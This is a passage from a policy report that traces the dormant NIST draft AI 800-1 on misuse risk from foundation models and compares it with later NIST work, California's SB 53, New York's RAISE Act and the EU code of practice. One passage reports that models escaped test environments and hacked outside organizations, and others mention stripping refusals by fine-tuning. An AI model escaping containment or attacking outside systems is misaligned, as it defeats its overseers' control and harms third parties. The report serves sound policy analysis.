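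The draft did depend on the old order for one important part, its definition of a dual-use foundation model. AISI had taken this from section 3(k), so NIST would have had to adopt the wording as its own or write a new definition. The new order offered no substitute. It used the definition of AI in the 2020 act, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. That definition includes spam filters, so it is too broad to identify the small group of models that AI 800-1 was about.

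### From AISI to CAISI

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (May 2025) reported that the institute had been left out of that year's AI summit in Paris and that the administration was about to rename it. In an early draft of the press release, the renamed body kept largely the same responsibilities.

On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the reorganized institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a name that dropped the word "safety." NIST (2025) confirmed that the center stayed inside the agency.

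Lutnick's stated reason was that censorship and regulation had been used "under the guise of national security" and had held innovators back. A week earlier, at an awards ceremony, he had said the government's role was to check whether a model was safe. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as adding, "And we're not going to regulate it." He wanted to improve voluntary arrangements instead.

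AI 800-1 was voluntary, so none of this explains why NIST would abandon it. Lutnick may have seen voluntary guidance as a step toward regulation, as the trade group SIIA had warned it could become, but he did not mention the document.

The center also received a new list of tasks. The current version, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, differs little from the 2025 one except that it replaces "AI" with "SI." The center is to:

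- develop guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversaries' systems, and follow how widely people adopt foreign ones;
- look for backdoors and other hidden weaknesses in adversaries' systems;
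- develop and carry out evaluations with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, and promote American leadership in international standards.

The first task leaves room for a document like AI 800-1. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows science and technology policy, listed that task among the center's duties in 2025, so the center kept the job of writing guidelines. But the new description of that job is narrower. In NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), AISI described its work as publishing "risk-based mitigation guidelines and safety mechanisms" for the responsible design, release and governance of advanced AI. CAISI's guidelines were to cover measurement and security. Red-teaming and protection against theft fit that description well, but advice on whether to release a model or what to tell the public about it fits less easily.

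The center is to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The second draft's two longest appendices on particular harms cover these subjects. The examples do not include sexual abuse imagery, which both drafts treated as a harm already happening, although the words "such as" do not exclude it.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the center as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name. That was a reasonable reading of the task list, and the center kept testing models and working with its British counterpart. The description was less accurate for advice to developers on managing misuse, since AI 800-1 made no further public progress.

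### What the AI Action Plan said about CAISI and open weights

Executive Order 14179 had also called for a national AI plan within 180 days, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summarized the plan's aim as finding and removing "onerous regulations" that held back American AI.

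The plan gave CAISI a central role in testing, recommending that it work with developers to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, drawing on other agencies' knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. It also recommended that CAISI examine adversaries' AI systems for vulnerabilities and foreign influence. NIST's own news described the plan as tasking CAISI with collaborating with leading American developers.

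The plan kept the concern with weapons and cyberattacks but moved much of the work to the government. Under AI 800-1, each developer would forecast its model's dangers, test for them and record its conclusions, whereas under the plan a government center would test models if their developers agreed. The two approaches are compatible, and the second draft of AI 800-1 had suggested that agencies contribute knowledge companies lack. However, a company can learn from a government test how dangerous its model is and still lack guidance on how to decide whether to release it.

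The plan was more favorable to open-weight models than either draft of AI 800-1. It said that the decision to release an open or closed model was fundamentally the developer's, and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. Some of its reasons, such as helping startups and protecting sensitive data, resembled NTIA's. It also said that American open models could become standard around the world, which would have strategic value.

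The AI Alliance had asked AISI to explain benefits of this kind, but the second draft did not. The plan and the draft do not contradict each other, since AISI also left the decision to developers. But the draft suggests that developers try an API first and warns that they cannot take back published weights, while the plan's passage on open models encourages their development and use. A final version written after July 2025 would probably have needed to say more about the advantages of publishing weights.

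The administration did not mention AI 800-1 in the plan, although it did name another NIST document that it wanted changed. It told NIST to revise the AI Risk Management Framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

Much of CAISI's published work on open weights has since consisted of testing Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released that June, according to NIST. These evaluations can warn potential users, but they cannot change what the developer did before release, when developers had their main opportunity to reduce the risk under AI 800-1.

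### From CAISI to CAISSI

The second change of name, which was unrelated to misuse, came from an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the order, which was to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence." The next day, NIST updated its main AI page, which dates from 2017. The page is now titled *Super intelligence*, and NIST cites Executive Order 14434 there as the reason for the new wording.

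CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It was using that name by October 2026, when it wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with two security agencies.

The order applies to new documents. Statutes, regulations and other documents already issued stay as they are unless someone changes them later, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). The order therefore did not rename AI 800-1 or affect its status. It uses "super intelligence" for everything the 2020 act calls artificial intelligence, so the term includes ordinary chatbots even though it suggests something far more capable.

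The order could eventually affect NIST's legal authority. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of super intelligence. Wiley expects the proposals to extend to the National AI Initiative Act and the laws that authorize NIST's work on AI standards. Only Congress can amend those laws, and until it does, NIST keeps the authority it still had after the 2023 order was revoked.

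### The status of the draft in December 2026

NIST has no single page that states what became of AI 800-1. Its status has to be pieced together from several official pages:

| NIST source | Date | Entry for AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's guidelines page | Updated January 17, 2025 | The second draft only, with comments due by March 15, 2025 |
| List of current drafts | Updated March 2, 2026 | Both drafts |
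| CAISSI's home page | November 2026 | None |
| News about AISI, CAISI and CAISSI | Early December 2026 | The release of the second draft, with nothing about a final version or a withdrawal |

In March 2026, a NIST page still presented the second draft as open for comment, but the page was out of date, as the deadline had passed a year earlier. *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in the independent database Digital Policy Alert, is a better guide. It recorded the consultation as closed on March 15, 2025, and in December 2025 it still listed NIST as processing the comments.

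NIST's list of current drafts is good evidence that the agency had not formally removed AI 800-1 by March 2026, but it does not show that anyone was still working on the document. The list includes both versions of AI 800-1, although the second replaced the first. It also includes drafts that NIST has since finalized, such as a 2021 proposal on bias in AI that became a final publication in 2022.

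The news list is the most useful of the four because it is recent and covers the center under all three of its names. It includes several smaller publications, so NIST would very likely have announced a final version there. A quiet withdrawal would be easier to miss, but nothing on these pages suggests one.

The guidance is therefore best described as an unfinished draft that appears dormant. AISI published the second draft 128 days after comments on the first closed. As of December 5, 2026, nearly five times as long (630 days) had passed since comments on the second draft closed.

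### Did NIST give the guidance a new number?

AI 800-1 was the first document in a series, and CAISI has continued the series with three others. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked for comments on AI 800-2 by March 31, 2026. It later issued AI 800-3 and AI 800-4. All three cover other subjects and have their own titles, so none is a final version of AI 800-1 under another number.

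In November 2026, NIST began to issue drafts about super intelligence as Special Publications numbered from 2400. One of them, SP 2400-801, has a number that is easy to confuse with AI 800-1, but it is about measuring how much a model helps people do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments on this draft by February 22, 2027.

The draft on uplift may be connected to AI 800-1, judging by its number, SP 2400-801. Earlier that month, NIST (2026) had published a new draft of its guide to attacks on machine learning as SP 2400-102. The previous edition was NIST AI 100-2, so NIST seems to have added the two parts of the old number together. Renumbered the same way, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801.

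That could mean NIST no longer plans to use the number for its misuse guidance, or only that the uplift draft was the first in its part of the new series. NIST has not said that SP 2400-801 replaces AI 800-1. The two documents also have different purposes. Uplift studies were one of many testing methods in the second draft of AI 800-1, which also covered security, release decisions, monitoring and disclosure.

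### Why did the work stop?

There is no official explanation, so any account of the motives is an interpretation. The obvious one is that officials may have preferred to leave the guidance unfinished for political reasons. It came from an order that Trump revoked on his first day, and the White House called Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" in a June 2026 fact sheet.

The draft's origin cannot be the whole explanation, because the administration kept other work that began under Biden, including the institute itself, its agreements with developers and its interest in weapons and cyberattacks. If origin had been the only problem, NIST could have removed the references to the order and published the draft under the 2020 act.

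A change of priorities would explain more. CAISI's tasks and the Action Plan emphasize government testing and competition with China, and the later documents in the series deal with narrower technical questions. General advice on how companies should manage risk and decide on releases is less central to that program. This explanation fits the public record, but nobody at NIST has confirmed it.

### What an unfinished draft can still do

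Developers can still use the second draft as they could in January 2025, and a final version would also have been voluntary. The main loss is that NIST never settled the questions commenters raised in March 2025. It did not respond publicly to the Center for AI Policy's request that companies set risk limits before testing, or to the Johns Hopkins researchers' request for a warning against making dangerous pathogens in tests.

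Because AI 800-1 is still a draft, it is also a weaker basis for anyone else's rules. A lawmaker or customer who required companies to follow it would be relying on text that NIST had offered for revision and a definition taken from a revoked order. SIIA feared that legislators would turn the guidance into law, but they are less likely to do that with a draft that NIST has not developed further.

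The draft's advice for developers who publish model weights is still as incomplete as it was when the comment period closed, even though the White House has since endorsed the benefits of openness.

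## What guidance covers the same ground now?

No single document has replaced AI 800-1. In late 2026, a US developer wanting guidance on all seven objectives would have to combine NIST publications on testing and security, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a European code of practice. Together, these cover testing best. The binding rules apply to far fewer models than AI 800-1 did, and only the European code covers how a developer releases a model in much detail.

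### What do the later AI 800 documents cover?

Two of the three later documents in NIST's AI 800 series are about measurement, and the third surveys problems in monitoring. None of them is about deciding whether to release a model.

AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organizations that test AI systems. Its three sections cover choosing benchmarks to suit a test's purpose, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST says that benchmarks cannot meet every goal of an evaluation but may be particularly useful to organizations with little time, expertise or money. The draft could therefore help small open-weight developers with the cheap first round of testing that AISI recommended in AI 800-1.

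NIST's *New Report* introduces AI 800-3, which covers the use of statistical models to interpret benchmark scores. This matters when a developer uses AISI's method of comparing a new model with an older one. If the new model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, its true success rate on such questions could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. The developer could not conclude from that score alone that the new model was more capable than an older model that had answered 55 correctly.

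AI 800-4 (NIST, 2026) draws on three workshops and a literature review to list gaps, barriers and open questions in monitoring AI systems after deployment. It records repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring, but does not provide that guidance. AISI did suggest specific monitoring practices 14 months earlier, in the second draft of AI 800-1.

NIST's November 2026 draft on uplift studies relates more closely to misuse, but it too is about measurement. Guidance from other governments has a similar limit. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, published a best-practice document that leaves out red-teaming and the interpretation of results. A developer could follow all these documents, get a reliable score and still have no advice on whether the score was too high for release.

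### Which models do the binding rules cover?

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers," companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller companies that train such models have fewer duties.

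New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it to resemble California's SB 53. The act uses that law's computing and revenue thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act also applies to US companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they comply by signing and following the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, declined. Companies that do not sign still have to meet the Act's requirements.

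| Rule | When it applies | Models covered | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | From January 1, 2026 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for companies above $500 million in revenue | No exemption |
| RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | The same thresholds | No exemption |
| EU AI Act and code | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Presumed systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | Exempts open-source models from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk |

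All these thresholds leave out many models that AI 800-1 was meant to cover. By a common rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That model is large enough for AISI's definition of a dual-use foundation model but falls below both computing thresholds. It would need about 240 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

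The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold, but SB 53 gives California no similar power. In 2024, GovAI suggested lighter practices for models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, whereas SB 53 exempts them.

People who adapt an open-weight model usually fall outside the European rules too. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, and removing a model's refusals takes far less than that.

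The state laws also face political opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, though the order could not repeal them by itself. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing.

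### Identifying misuse and setting limits

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it applies mitigations when a model may pose a catastrophic risk. These requirements partly cover Objectives 1 and 2 of AI 800-1, though the law does not require detailed threat profiles.

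It also covers a narrower set of harms. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons can qualify. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital in which a criminal directed the model step by step would probably fall outside that part of the definition, although AISI's cyber appendix covered this kind of assistance.

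SB 53 also has its own version of marginal risk. It excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because an older open-weight model gives the same dangerous instructions. This partly avoids the problem of a baseline that rises with each open release. However, the exclusion applies only to information, so it doesn't settle how to compare models that carry out tasks.

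The European code has more detailed requirements. Signatories must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and look for other systemic risks. For each risk, they must define levels in advance, explain which levels they would accept and include a safety margin. As in the first draft of AI 800-1, the developer chooses how much risk is acceptable.

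Neither SB 53 nor the code's list of four risks specifically includes sexual abuse imagery. Federal guidance on it comes from NIST's 2024 generative AI companion to the AI Risk Management Framework. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, the companion suggests mechanisms to prevent systems from generating such material. It also suggests procedures for deactivating a system when necessary, which would work only for hosted models.

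The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act reduces the harm after someone has made and posted an image, whereas AI 800-1 also recommended that model developers prevent people from making such images.

### Protecting weights that a company plans to publish

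SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The requirement no longer applies once the weights are published, which settles the AI Alliance's concern about Objective 3 that a duty to prevent theft might imply that models should be closed.

The European code similarly requires security measures until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are already public, on the reasoning that stealing the weaker model would give an attacker little new. This baseline also rises over time, since each more capable open model allows companies to protect more of their closed models less strictly.

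Developers can get practical advice from the guidance NIST finalized in 2024 on secure software development for generative AI and dual-use foundation models. NIST is also writing a Cyber AI Profile, which will apply its general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarizes discussions from January 2026 that were to inform the next draft. A draft NIST catalog of attacks on AI systems, open for comment until December 18, 2026, gives security teams a shared vocabulary. These documents are more useful for building defenses than for deciding how much security a particular misuse risk justifies, which was AISI's question in Objective 3.

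### Deciding whether to release a model

Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not set a level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model. It defines deployment to include giving others a model to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

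The company must also follow its own framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework rules out publishing a model above a certain capability level, doing so anyway could break the law. The law makes these voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this prohibition.

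The European code comes closest to Objective 5. Signatories agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, their options include adding mitigations, restricting the model's release or keeping it off the market. The code also lists withdrawal and recall, which cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

The code addresses this problem elsewhere by asking for safeguards that withstand attacks such as harmful fine-tuning, given how the developer releases the model. A developer that released its model openly and relied mainly on refusal training would struggle to meet this condition, unless the model was safe enough without its refusals.

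The federal government has focused on testing models instead of advising on their release. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models." The government then asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected "trusted partners," including operators of critical infrastructure.

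This resembles the early access for defenders that AISI's cyber appendix recommended. It could be valuable before an open release if the developer waits for the partners to act. But the order's assessment does not cover biological or chemical misuse, and participation is voluntary.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It wants independent, federally funded research centers to assess models first, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order lacks. Both changes would make the process more credible, but neither would give developers guidance on whether to publish a model's weights after the trusted partners had used it.

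### Monitoring, incidents and disclosure

The main new federal guidance on incidents deals with a different problem from AI 800-1. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents with limited supervision. The practices range from preparing for an incident to telling the government and the public about it.

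Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance came out in October, after a summer in which several companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organizations. The guidance's definition of an incident covers agents that take significant actions without instructions, but not actions that an operator or attacker directed, which were the subject of AI 800-1. Some of the preparation, such as limiting agents' access and working with outside evaluators, could help with both.

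NIST is also considering broader work that would include misuse. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarizes a May NIST workshop, with more than 400 participants, on attacks against AI systems and on harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The areas it lists for future work are monitoring, information sharing, resources for model developers, and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, so the AI Alliance's 2024 question about how companies should divide responsibility is still open.

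The binding rules are more specific about reporting serious incidents, but they differ on what developers must report and how quickly. Under SB 53, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report to New York. Signatories to the European code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which can include the theft of model weights.

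If someone stole the weights of a signatory's unreleased model, the company would have to report the theft to the EU's AI Office even if nobody had yet been hurt. The part of SB 53's definition that covers stolen weights applies only if death or bodily injury results, so the company might not have to tell California. The Center for AI Policy had asked AISI to close a similar gap in its guidance.

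Misuse of an open-weight model is still difficult to detect. The European code suggests indirect methods such as watching public forums, social media, software repositories and known malware. AISI's second draft suggested similar methods. SB 53 requires frameworks to explain how a company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but does not specify any monitoring that would work for downloaded copies.

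SB 53 covers Objective 7 more fully. When a developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a report describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far it involved outside evaluators. It can redact details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers, which is firmer than AISI's advice to "protect and reward" them. The law does not require the protections that AISI recommended for outside researchers, such as safe harbors and bounty programs.

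### Have developers adopted AI 800-1?

There is little evidence that companies have followed AISI's guidance. OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss resembles it most clearly, but that does not show OpenAI was following it. Companies had already developed many of the recommended methods, and AISI drew on existing industry practice when it wrote the guidance.

SB 53 could create a clearer record of which standards companies use, because it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry best practices. A company could cite AI 800-1 there, but the law does not name it, and an unfinished draft is an awkward choice for a company that needs to show it follows a recognized standard.

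People can use a NIST document while it is still a draft. NAAIMES was recommending AI 800-2 as a source on testing AI agents within six months of the first draft. Other organizations can adopt such technical advice more easily because they do not have to agree on what level of risk is acceptable.

### Where are the gaps?

The table compares each objective of AI 800-1 with the most relevant alternatives for a US developer in December 2026. SB 53 applies only to developers above its thresholds, and the EU code applies to companies that have signed it.

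| Objective | Main sources now | Open-weight release | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify misuse | SB 53, EU code | Same general duties | Detailed threat profiles, especially for smaller models |
| 2. Plan | SB 53, EU code | EU code considers how the model is released | A shared limit on acceptable risk |
| 3. Protect the model | SB 53, EU code, NIST security guidance | Protection of the weights can end at publication | A clear way to match security to misuse risk |
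| 4. Measure risk | AI 800-2, AI 800-3, draft uplift guidance | Few specific instructions | Final NIST advice on testing modified weights |
| 5. Decide on release | EU code; SB 53 enforces a company's own framework | EU code asks for safeguards that resist fine-tuning | US criteria for publishing weights |
| 6. Monitor and respond | EU code, SB 53 incident rules, AI 800-4 | EU code suggests watching public sources | A reliable way to detect private misuse |
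| 7. Disclose | SB 53, EU code | Same duties | Public reports from developers below the thresholds |
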